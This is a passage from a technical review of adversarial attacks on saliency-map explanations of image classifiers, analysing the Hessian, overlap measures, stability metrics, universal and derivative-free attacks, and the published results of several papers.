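where $u_1$ reads the first 5,000 features and $u_2$ reads the other 5,000. Each unit gives all its features the same weight, $1/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.0141$, so that both weight vectors have length 1. The derivative with respect to a feature is then $0.0141\,u_1$ in the first group and $0.0141\,u_2$ in the second.

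Suppose $u_1 = 1.2$ and $u_2 = 1.0$. Every feature of the first group outranks every feature of the second, and the top 5,000 are exactly the first group. (Values of about 1 are what such weights produce when the features have a typical size of 1 and follow no pattern related to the weights.) The attacker has a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.002$, lowers every feature in the first group by that amount and raises every feature in the second. The tiny changes add up, since $5000 \times 0.002 \times 0.0141 \approx 0.14$:

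| | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $S$ | Top 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.220 | First group |
| Aligned perturbation | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.212 | Second group |
| Typical random signs | 1.20 ± 0.002 | 1.00 ± 0.002 | 1.220 ± 0.003 | First group |

The aligned perturbation completely replaces the top 5,000 features while lowering the score by 0.7%. Random signs of the same size nearly cancel within each group and move each unit by about 0.002. Reversing the two groups would require closing a gap of 0.2 between the units, about 70 times the change that random signs typically make in that difference. Random signs would need a budget of 0.14 to have even a one-in-six chance of reversing the groups, a hundred times the 0.0014 at which the aligned perturbation brings them level.

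The general formulas give the same result. The Hessian has two eigenvalues of 1 and 9,998 of zero, so $n = 2$. Random signs change the gradient by about $0.002\times\sqrt2 = 0.0028$, and the aligned perturbation changes it by 0.2, a ratio of $\sqrt{10000/2} \approx 71$.

A large change in the gradient can still leave the ranking intact. If the attacker raises all 10,000 features by 0.002, the change in the gradient again has length 0.2. But $u_1$ becomes 1.34 and $u_2$ becomes 1.14, so the first group stays ahead, and the score jumps by 27%. Both this perturbation and the earlier one align with an eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue, but only the earlier one swaps the groups. The top-k attack treats the leading features differently from the rest, so in this example its first step has the signs needed for the swap.

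Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of pairs. If $H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian, the gap between the derivatives for features $i$ and $j$ changes by about $(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta$, so the gap depends on how differently the two features respond, and a response that they share drops out. For perturbations of total length at most $r$, they give a lower bound on the average gap along the line from the original picture to the perturbed one:

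$$\text{average gap} \ge \text{original gap} - \tfrac{r}{2}\,\|H_i - H_j\|_2$$

They conclude that reducing the Hessian, as defenses that smooth the network do, isn't enough by itself to protect a ranking. Two features with nearly equal saliency scores can swap places however small the Hessian is, as long as it isn't zero.

### Why the label can survive

To first order, a perturbation changes the class score by $\nabla S\cdot\delta$, which is small if $\delta$ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In the two-unit example, the swapping perturbation is about 95° from the gradient, while the perturbation that raises everything is about 5° from it.

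Ghorbani and colleagues computed, for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the angle between the gradient, along which the score changes fastest, and the leading singular vector of the Hessian (the $v_1$ above), along which the map changes fastest. They used their CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained with softplus without loss of accuracy. They describe the two directions as generally orthogonal and plot the angles as a histogram on an axis from 30° to 150°, but give no average or spread. A second histogram, for influence functions on the 200 flower pictures, has an axis from 75° to 105°.

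If the network imposed no relation between score and map, we should expect angles near 90°, because two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within 2 or 3 degrees of perpendicular. An axis as wide as 30° to 150° suggests, but doesn't prove, that many angles were further from 90° than this. Even a few degrees can matter. At 85°, a perturbation along $v_1$ changes the score by 9% as much as the perturbation of the same length that changes it most, which is about five times the typical effect of a random direction.

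The attack also follows its own objective instead of $v_1$, so the measured direction isn't quite the one it uses. The unchanged labels in the attack experiments are therefore better evidence than the angles that the label can survive. The preprint concludes that the fragility of the interpretation "is orthogonal" to that of the prediction, which the published AAAI version softens to "can be".

An appendix to the preprint tries to derive the orthogonality for a network with one hidden layer, $S = \sum_j a_j\,g(w_j\cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are all perpendicular to one another. The Hessian is then

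$$H = \sum_j a_j\,g''(w_j\cdot x)\,w_jw_j^\top$$

and its top eigenvector points along a single weight vector $w_k$, the one with the largest $|a_j\,g''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|_2^2$. The gradient, $\sum_j a_j\,g'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j$, mixes all of them. The appendix concludes that the two directions are not parallel unless $g' = g''$.

That conclusion is much weaker than the "orthogonality" in the appendix's heading. If $h$ hidden units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $w_k$ is $1/\sqrt h$. The angle is 45° for two units and 84° for a hundred, so near-orthogonality requires many active units. The stated exception also looks wrong. With $g(u) = e^u$, the first and second derivatives are equal, but the gradient still mixes all the units and isn't parallel to $w_k$. The two directions are parallel when only unit $k$ contributes to the gradient,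 whatever the activation function.

A better argument, I think, doesn't need the top eigenvector to be perpendicular to anything. 

An attacker needs only a direction in which the gradient changes a lot and the score barely changes. Keeping the score fixed, to first order, imposes one condition on the perturbation. A single neuron has only one curved direction, and the condition rules it out. Two neurons have two curved directions, so the condition leaves one free. In the example, moving along the free direction makes one group of features more important and the other less. Moving from $(u_1, u_2) = (1.2, 1.0)$ to $(1.0, 1.2)$ reverses the ranking and leaves $S$ at exactly 1.22, with a perturbation budget of 0.0028. In a deep network, the scores of rival classes also matter, so there is one condition per class. Some directions remain free as long as there are more curved directions than classes.

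The score doesn't even have to stay fixed, because the label changes only when another class scores higher. If SqueezeNet labels a picture "monarch" with 99.9% confidence, the monarch score is at least 6.9 above every other class's score, since $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$. A perturbation can remove much of that lead without changing the label.

### Why random noise still reorders many pixels

The two-unit model predicts that random-sign perturbations don't change the ranking, but on SqueezeNet they push most of the top 1,000 pixels out of the top 1,000. The model has a wide gap between the scores of its two groups, whereas the scores in a real map run almost continuously from highest to lowest.

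Suppose that 51,529 pixel scores follow an exponential distribution. The 1,000th-ranked pixel then has about 3.9 times the average score, and its score differs from its neighbors' by about 0.025%. With gaps that small, almost any change reorders something. The top 1,000 pixels stay the same only if each of them still outscores each of the other 50,529, which amounts to 50.5 million comparisons. The label depends on only 999 comparisons, all of which have a wide margin in the monarch picture.

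Near-ties explain only part of the disruption. If every pixel's score in this example changed by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1% of the boundary score, about 98% of the top 1,000 pixels would stay in the top 1,000. At 10%, about 84% would stay. To reduce the overlap to 30%, the standard deviation would have to be more than half the boundary score. So unless real scores are bunched far more tightly than in an exponential distribution, random signs at $\varepsilon = 8$ must also change many individual scores substantially.

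Dombrowski and colleagues found similar evidence when they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, or about 6 gray levels, to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. On a ReLU network trained without protective measures, the average Pearson correlation between the maps before and after was 0.32 for the simple gradient and 0.53 for IG. Swapping two nearly equal scores hardly affects a Pearson correlation, so values this low mean that the scores themselves changed. The network's accuracy fell much more slowly than the correlation as the noise increased.

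The overall shape of a map can survive such changes, as it mostly did on SqueezeNet, because viewers see regions, and averaging over a region cancels independent changes. If every pixel in a 10 × 10 block changes at random by half its score, the block's average changes by only about 5%. The center of mass moves even less because it averages over the entire picture. But an optimized perturbation can push all the scores in a region the same way, as in the two-unit example, and averaging doesn't cancel these changes.

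The cancellation is also evidence about $n$. If one direction carried all the curvature, random noise could change the gradient only along $v_1$, and its effect would be a weaker version of the aligned attack's, with whole regions gaining or losing importance together. Scattered local changes require many curved directions. The advantage of an optimized perturbation on SqueezeNet is therefore probably well below 314. The overlap figures don't show how far below, because once most of the leading pixels have been displaced, a larger change to the gradient can displace only the few that remain.

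## Whether a low overlap score means a different explanation

Top-k intersection counts only exact pixel matches. If a map's top k pixels are scattered over the image and a perturbation moves the importance of each one to the pixel next to it, the overlap would fall to zero, though a viewer would hardly notice the change.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes saliency maps look more fragile than they are and makes random noise look like a strong attack. If they are right, the overlap of under 30% after random sign perturbations on SqueezeNet is weak evidence that the explanation changed, and the even lower figures for optimized attacks should be re-examined.

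### How random noise compares with optimized attacks

Kamath and colleagues support the claim about noise with an experiment on IG maps for ordinarily trained convolutional networks. They perturbed each picture with its own random signs, then repeated the test with one fixed pattern of random signs for all pictures.

| Pictures | Budget ε | k | Top-k intersection, own noise | Top-k intersection, one pattern | ρ, own noise | ρ, one pattern |
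|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5 | 100 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 8 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flower | 8 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

This experiment doesn't include an optimized attack, so it can't show that noise is as strong as one. Most of the drop in overlap also occurs at large budgets. On MNIST, the noise changes every pixel by 30% of the range, which anyone would see. At a budget of 8, more than 80% of the leading pixels remain in the leading set.

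Kamath and colleagues stress that a single fixed noise pattern can disturb maps more than separate noise for each picture. This happened clearly only on MNIST, and the fixed pattern disturbed maps less on traffic signs and flowers. Averaged over all possible patterns, the two kinds of noise must disturb maps equally, because each picture receives noise with random signs either way. The differences in the table therefore come from chance in drawing a single pattern, or from some difference in the setup.

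Elsewhere, the paper directly compares the attacks with random signs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the flowers and ImageNet. On ordinarily trained networks, the top-k attack lowered the overlap more than random signs did on all four collections, and the mass-center attack did so on all but Fashion-MNIST, where it left an overlap of 0.56 and random signs left 0.54. On the flowers, random signs left 0.82 and the top-k attack 0.18. The claim that noise can match an optimized attack therefore rests on one near-tie, though the complaint about near misses doesn't depend on that claim.

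### Giving credit for near misses

The remedy that Kamath and colleagues propose is to count a leading pixel as kept if the other map has a leading pixel close by. Let $B$ be the top-k set of the original map and $B'$ that of the new one. Let $N_w(B)$ contain every pixel that lies in a square of $2w+1$ by $2w+1$ pixels around some member of $B$. There are then two scores:

$$\frac{|B\cap N_w(B')|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|B'\cap N_w(B)|}{k}$$

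The first, which the paper calls w-LENS-prec@k, is the share of old leaders with a new leader nearby. The second, w-LENS-recall@k, is the share of new leaders with an old leader nearby. LENS stands for "locality-sensitive". With $w=0$, both equal the plain top-k intersection.

In the symmetric move among the five-pixel examples, the top two pixels change from 1 and 5 to 2 and 4. In the reshuffle, they change from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. Plain overlap is 0 for each change, so it doesn't distinguish them. For the symmetric move, both scores rise to 1 at $w=1$ because pixel 1 is next to pixel 2 and pixel 5 is next to pixel 4. For the reshuffle, both scores are still 0 at $w=1$ and reach 0.5 at $w=2$.

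For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues average each map over the same small squares before ranking the pixels. This raised both Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ under the top-k attack on every collection they tested. But the averaged correlation doesn't always agree with the tolerant overlap. For the symmetric move, averaging with $w=1$ raises ρ only from −0.67 to −0.11, because the middle pixel ranks last in the averaged original and first after the move.

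Babadi and Karimipour report another measure that accounts for distance, the earth mover's distance. It is the least total work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of importance moved times the distance it moves. The earth mover's distance is 0.5 for the symmetric move and 1.65 for the reshuffle, and it doesn't require choosing a $w$.

The choice of $w$ matters because a larger window can only raise the scores, and a large enough one gives any two maps a perfect score. The scores rose quickly for one of the flower pictures. After a top-k attack on its IG map, the plain overlap was 0.14, but the two scores were 0.37 and 0.25 at $w=1$, and 0.62 and 0.40 at $w=2$.

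### What unrelated maps would score

A more tolerant measure also has a higher chance level. If the $k$ leaders of one map were scattered at random over $d$ pixels, a given pixel would have at least one of them within its window with a probability of about

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

For a 128 × 128-pixel flower picture with $k=1000$, this is 0.43 at $w=1$ and 0.79 at $w=2$. The rise from 0.14 to 0.62 in the example is therefore not evidence that the map survived the attack.

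The table compares the averages Kamath and colleagues report for IG on ordinarily trained networks with this chance level. Each cell gives the plain overlap, the share of old top features with a new one nearby, and the share of new top features with an old one nearby.

| Pictures | Top-k attack | Mass-center attack | Random signs | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | 0.46 / 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.13 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
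| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | 0.38 / 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.13 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Flower, w = 2 | 0.18 / 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.06 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | 0.05 / 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.62 / 0.62 |

Kamath and colleagues emphasize MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the first tolerant score is above 90% although the plain overlap under the top-k attack is near 40%. They conclude that the attack mostly causes local changes on these pictures. This looks right for Fashion-MNIST, where both tolerant scores are above 90% and well above chance. It is only half right for MNIST, where almost every old leader has a new one beside it but 38% of the new leaders are not next to any old one. This pattern would appear if importance had spread out over the picture, since widely scattered new leaders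 would be near almost every old one.

The chance level in the last column is a rough guide, because the top-ranked pixels in real maps tend to cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less of the picture. If the 1,000 top-ranked pixels of an ImageNet map filled one solid block, their windows would cover under 3% of the picture, compared with 62% if the pixels were scattered at random. Comparing the maps of unrelated pictures would give a realistic chance level, and Kamath and colleagues note that the measure allows this.

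The problem is worse for a variant they call top-k-div. They suspect that attacks succeed partly because the top-ranked pixels crowd into one small area, so this variant picks top pixels greedily and excludes the surroundings of each one already picked. This raises the scores sharply. The flower picture with a plain overlap of 0.14 scores 0.95 at $w=2$, and ImageNet pictures under the top-k attack average 0.73 and 0.75 at $w=3$. But the windows around 1,000 pixels that must be spaced apart cover between 31% and 95% of an ImageNet picture, so the spacing alone could produce scores close to these.

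### Which attacks still change the map

On ImageNet, allowing for small shifts separates random noise from the optimized attacks. With $w=3$, a top-ranked pixel can shift by up to three pixels in each direction and still count as kept. This raises both scores from 0.31 to 0.85 under random signs, but under the two attacks they stay between 0.21 and 0.40. After an attack, most of the original top-ranked pixels have no new top-ranked pixel within three pixels, so the attack has moved the importance to a different place.

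This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' remark that random noise left the overall shape of the maps intact. It also agrees with the center-of-mass results, which don't depend on a choice of window and show a larger shift under the mass-center attack than under random signs. So the objection applies well to the baseline, where the plain overlap of around 30% overstates the change, but much less to the optimized attacks on photographs.

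However, random signs do harm at least one method. Kamath and colleagues tested several methods on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with about 500 ImageNet pictures. With $w=3$, the share of new leaders close to an old one was 79% for the simple gradient, 76% for DeepLIFT and 71% for IG. It was only 25% for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method from which DeepLIFT developed.

The tolerant scores may be high on the smaller pictures because the attacks never aimed to lower them. Kamath and colleagues tested this by rewriting the top-k attack to lower the first tolerant score at $w=1$ directly. The new attack was weaker than the original by both plain overlap and the tolerant score. They conclude that attacking such measures may require fundamentally different ideas. The search may also have lacked a good direction, since the tolerant score counts pixels and so changes only in jumps,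 as plain overlap does. The failure doesn't show that maps are safe from an attacker who finds a better substitute for the score, such as a smooth objective that moves importance out of the whole neighborhood of the original top-ranked pixels.

### What viewers notice

All of these measures are proxies for a person's judgment. Ghorbani and colleagues support their preference for the center of mass with example maps but report no user study.

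Kamath and colleagues surveyed viewers, showing them a flower picture with two IG maps in each question. Usually one map came from the original picture and the other from a perturbed version, but participants weren't told which was which. They could answer that both maps explain the picture well and are similar, that both explain it well but are dissimilar, that only one (A or B) does, or that neither does.

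The paper labels one category of survey answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure. This category received 70% of the answers for one picture under the top-k attack, 81% for a second, and 94% for a picture with random noise. But it combines three answers: that the maps are similar, that both are good but dissimilar, and that only the perturbed map explains the picture. People who gave either of the last two had noticed a difference. For one pair of maps, more than half of the people whose answers fell into the category preferred the perturbed map. The survey therefore shows that viewers often don't favor the original map, but it doesn't show that they fail to see a change.

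The evidence is also thin. Kamath and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but their percentages would fit 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers. The picture with random noise was unusual, because its plain overlap was 0.36 and the average for flowers under random signs is 0.82. Of the two attacked pictures, the one with the higher agreement (81%) scored lower on both measures, with a plain overlap of 0.08 against 0.34 and a tolerant score of 0.52 against 0.93. With so few answers, the difference in agreement could easily be chance.

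In one example, the tolerant scores also conflict with the designers' own visual judgment. They show an MNIST digit with two perturbed maps and describe the second as looking less like the original than the first. The plain overlap scores, 0.68 and 0.62, match that order, but the tolerant scores at $w=1$ are 0.99 and 1.0, which reverse it.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a larger and more careful study of a related question. Its 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They rated simple gradient maps from three differently trained networks for each of 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, the maps from the ordinarily trained networks averaged 2.0 for trust and 2.1 for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. Participants often described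 these maps as too noisy.

Nobody in the study saw a map both before and after an attack, so its results don't show which changes people notice. They do suggest that experienced viewers put little trust in ordinary gradient maps, even ones that haven't been attacked. If so, these viewers may not have a firm interpretation of the original map for an attack to change.

To test the claim about perception, researchers would show people pairs of maps with known values of each measure, including pairs from identical pictures as a control, and ask whether both maps highlight the same part of the picture. For the clinical case, they would check whether the doctor would take the biopsy from a different place. None of these studies included a test like this.

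### Whether the same label makes two pictures similar

Kamath and colleagues question how to compare two maps, while Kiourti and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025), question which pictures should have matching maps. In the attack, two pictures count as similar if they look alike and get the same label. Kiourti and colleagues consider this criterion too weak, because the network's outputs for the two pictures can still differ substantially. The map might then change for a good reason, and the low overlap score would reflect a weakness of the network rather than of the saliency method.

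They call a picture $\tilde x$ similar to $x$ if

$$|S_y(x)-S_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

where $y$ is the predicted class, $S_y$ is its score before the softmax (its logit), and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits that the tester chooses. In their tests, the label must also stay the same. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such similar pictures:

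$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|R(x)-R(\tilde x)\|_2$$

A lower value means a more stable method. The similar pictures come from a small generative network trained separately for each original, on about 1,500 copies of it. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

They argue that random noise is a poor way to produce similar pictures because it often changes the label. When they added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, about half of the noisy pictures were misclassified, and between −0.06 and 0.06, 85% were. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 kept the right label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.05 changes a pixel by at most 13 gray levels. These figures seem to describe noisy copies of a single CIFAR-10 picture, though, and some pictures change label after much smaller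 changes than others. The problem still matters for anyone who uses noise as a baseline, because a new label changes the map by itself.

For the main experiment, Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks on each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays), one properly and one for only an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, the two networks reached 84% and 57% accuracy. They then ranked saliency methods by stability on both networks. OSR gave the same order on both. The order changed under an older measure, which compares an image's map with the maps of nearby training images. On CIFAR-10, that measure placed IG last on the well-trained network and fourth on the poorly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues take OSR's constant order as evidence that it measures the method and not the network.

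That conclusion has some gaps. OSR uses the raw distance between maps, so a method with larger scores gets a larger value even if its ranking of pixels never changes. This could help keep the order of the methods constant, but it can't be the whole reason, since the older measure uses the same distance. OSR is also an average, so a method can do well on it even if an optimized perturbation reverses its pixel ranking.

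The requirement that outputs be close is also looser in practice than in the definition. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set $\delta$ high and rely on the label to keep the score from changing too much. Their example pictures use a $\delta$ of 5. If the network is 99.9% confident and the predicted class's score falls by 5 while the others stay the same, its confidence drops to 87%. The generator's loss term, as printed, even encourages large falls, because it penalizes any picture whose score has fallen by less than $\delta$ and does not penalize larger falls. So the experiments come close to the same-label test that the paper criticizes.

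A strict limit wouldn't rule out the attack either, because the ranking in the two-unit example reversed with no change in the class score. A check on the outputs would exclude cases like the two "hay" pictures, but probably not the main result, where confidence barely changed.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, a 2022 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, proposes measures that divide the change in a map by the change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output. Dividing by the change in output, instead of limiting it, gives a very large ratio when the map changes and the output hardly does. Bhusal and colleagues use this ratio and describe maps that change noticeably while the class scores vary only slightly.

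### Whether the map is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the saliency method is at fault. A simple gradient map gives the network's sensitivity at one exact image. Perturbing the image changes that sensitivity, so the two maps can differ and both be correct.

On this view, a low overlap can correctly reflect a real change, and a method that always produced the same map would fail to show that change. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly notes that a measure that strictly limits how fast an explanation may change with the input makes the explanation insensitive to every small perturbation, including those that change the prediction.

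Kiourti and colleagues found some evidence of a trade-off between stability and fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a neutral value and checking how well the pixels' summed scores predicted the drop in the class score. IG and the product of input and gradient had low stability but high fidelity. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity.

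However, the comparison isn't quite fair to SmoothGrad. IG scores add up to the difference in class score between the picture and a reference, so they estimate the effect of removing pixels. SmoothGrad scores are averaged derivatives, and a large derivative at a pixel that already has the neutral value doesn't predict the effect of removing it. The low fidelity may come from what the scores mean rather than from their stability. Applying the same smoothing to IG and measuring fidelity again would separate these two explanations.

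## Attacks that need less access to the model

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues needs the network's weights to differentiate the saliency map, and it runs a new search for every picture. An attacker may not have the weights, or the pictures may arrive too quickly to run a search for each one.

Three later untargeted attacks relax these requirements. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia, 2022) computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every picture. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) searches without derivatives, using only the model's outputs and saliency maps. *eXIAA* (November 2025) blends in features from another picture without a search.

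Their budgets differ, so the table converts them to gray levels on the 0–255 scale, assuming that the published values are for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Weights needed | Work for each new picture | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Yes | 300 steps | At most 8 per pixel |
| Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia | Yes, to compute the pattern | None | Typically 9 per pixel on Tiny-ImageNet, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 |
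| Huang and colleagues | No | 500,000 saliency maps | At most 7.7 per pixel on CIFAR-10, 12.8 on CelebA |
| *eXIAA* | No | One map of another picture | At most 7.7 to 38 per pixel, depending on the setting |

The universal patterns have a limit on total length instead of a cap on each pixel. The table gives the root-mean-square change for color pictures of 64 × 64 pixels (Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet) and 32 × 32 pixels (CIFAR-10). Individual pixels can change by more than this value.

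### One pattern for every picture

The idea of a universal perturbation comes from attacks on the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that make a network misclassify most natural pictures, and reported that the patterns also work well on other networks. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia look for patterns that change the saliency map instead. They average the dissimilarity over $n$ training pictures:

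$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(R(x_i),\,R(x_i+\delta+Z)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the squared Euclidean distance between the two maps, and $Z$ is a little random noise. Without the noise, the search would stay at $\delta=0$, for the same reason as in the mass-center attack.

Their first method, UPI-Grad, goes through the training pictures in small batches. For each batch, it moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the average dissimilarity, then shrinks $\delta$ if it is longer than $\varepsilon$.

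The second method, UPI-PCA, looks only for the best direction. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the dissimilarity for picture $i$ at a slightly noisy copy of it. Suppose that each picture could receive the pattern at its own strength $c_i$, at a cost of $\lambda c_i^2/2$. To first order, the gain for that picture is

$$c_i\,(\delta\cdot g_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}c_i^2$$

which is largest at $c_i = (\delta\cdot g_i)/\lambda$, where it equals $(\delta\cdot g_i)^2/2\lambda$. The best direction therefore maximizes the sum of $(\delta\cdot g_i)^2$ over all pictures. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the $g_i$, or in other words the direction that the gradients of different pictures have most in common.

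The theory and the published algorithm average different quantities. In the theory, each row is the average of $g_i$ over the noise. For a smooth network and small noise, this average should be close to zero, because the dissimilarity grows about equally in opposite directions and the gradients at $+Z$ and $-Z$ cancel. The algorithm draws new noise for every batch and in effect averages the squares $(\delta\cdot g_i)^2$, which do not cancel. The algorithm is therefore the better guide for reimplementing the method.

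### How much strength a universal pattern gives up

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia divide the distance between the old and new maps by the length of the old one. A value of 0 means no change. Two unrelated maps of equal length, with positive and negative scores, would give a value of about 1.41. The table gives averages over the test pictures for two convolutional networks, and for UPI-PCA it shows the better of two versions. Every perturbation has the same length for a given dataset.

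| Method, pictures, network | Random noise | UPI-PCA | UPI-Grad | Universal pattern made to change labels | Separate search per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Simple gradient, Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Simple gradient, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Simple gradient, CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
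| IG, Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| IG, Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| IG, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| IG, CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia are generous in describing the universal patterns as often only "a little weaker" than separate searches. Beyond the change that random noise causes, UPI-Grad adds between 24% and 70% as much change as a separate search does, and about half as much in four of the eight rows. In five of the eight rows, UPI-PCA does no better than a universal pattern designed to change labels, so most of its effect may not be specific to saliency maps.

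However, the separate searches didn't have to preserve the label. An appendix lists fooling rates, the percentage of pictures whose label changes. For IG on these four networks, the rates were between 25% and 60% for the separate searches and between 6% and 20% for UPI-Grad. The original attack would have discarded the pictures whose label changed, so the gap between universal patterns and separate searches that keep the label is probably smaller than the table suggests.

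One MNIST result also shows that a separate search can fail badly. On a small convolutional network, the search reached a dissimilarity of 1.02 for the simple gradient, hardly more than the 1.01 from random noise, while UPI-PCA reached 1.50. The universal pattern has the same length as the search's perturbations and was therefore a valid option, so the search missed much better perturbations.

### Transfer between methods and networks

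An attacker still needs the weights of some network to compute a universal pattern. Without the victim's weights, an attacker could train a similar network, compute the perturbation on that network and hope that it transfers to the victim's.

There is less evidence that map-changing perturbations transfer than that label-changing ones do. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia report that UPI-PCA patterns generalize better than UPI-Grad patterns, although UPI-Grad is stronger in the main comparison. They also find that the patterns computed for IG correlate strongly with those for the simple gradient. Wang and colleagues asked whether an attacker can disturb IG maps with a perturbation made for the simple gradient, which takes much less compute than IG. The correlation suggests that this can work, at least for universal patterns.

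For text, where the features are words, *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) tests whether perturbations transfer between models and between explanation methods. Transferred perturbations still altered the explanations, but less than perturbations made for the model and method under attack. The paper also tests a "semi-universal" attack, which fixes a general policy in advance but lets the specific change depend on the text. This attack also lowered the correlation between the original and altered maps.

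In 2026, Babadi and Karimipour reported that their attack needs only partial access to the model and that its perturbations generalize across architectures and explanation methods. Because the attack is targeted, the result is little evidence of how well untargeted perturbations transfer.

### Searching without derivatives

Huang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate pictures by selection and random variation. The attacker submits each candidate to the model and receives a prediction and a saliency map. The fitness of a candidate $x'$ is

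$$F(x') = I_c\cdot D\big(R(x),R(x')\big), \qquad D = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PCC}}$$

where PCC is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, and $I_c$ is 1 if the label is unchanged and −1 if it has changed. A candidate whose map has a correlation of 0.5 with the original gets a fitness of 2 if it keeps the label and −2 if it doesn't. If the correlation falls to 0.1, the fitness is 10 or −10.

The search then repeats three operations:

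1. Choose parents at random, with a probability proportional to fitness.
2. Exchange a random half of the pixel values between two parents to produce two children.
3. Change some of the children's values at random, keeping every child within the budget.

The printed formula for the first operation would give negative probabilities to candidates with a changed label, so an implementation has to exclude those candidates or shift the scale. Huang and colleagues also treat the correlation as between 0 and 1, which implies taking its absolute value. The search then favors a map unrelated to the original over a reversed one, since a correlation of −1 would count as no change.

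With a population of 1,000 and 500 rounds, the search evaluates 500,000 maps for each picture. An attacker who can run the model locally can do this quickly. One Nvidia A100 processor computed 1,000 IG maps for CIFAR-10 in 0.33 seconds, so the maps for a full search would take under three minutes. An attacker who has to query a remote service would need to send half a million nearly identical pictures, which the operator could easily notice. A smaller search may be enough, since the correlation in the example from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, settled after 300 rounds, and a population above 500 brought little improvement.

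The genetic algorithm found much larger changes than random sampling did with the same number of maps. On CIFAR-10, the largest mean squared difference between maps, averaged over 100 pictures, was 42.4 for the genetic algorithm and 0.59 for random sampling. The corresponding values were 3.2 and 0.013 on CelebA. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where they were 1.5 and 0.27.

On CIFAR-10, where the budget is close to the original 8 gray levels, the maps that the search found were almost uncorrelated with the original maps. For a ResNet-20 network, the average correlation was 0.02 for gradient times input, 0.04 for IG and 0.02 for DeepLIFT. IG kept the highest correlation of the three methods on all four architectures, which agrees with the original experiments, but its highest value was only 0.12.

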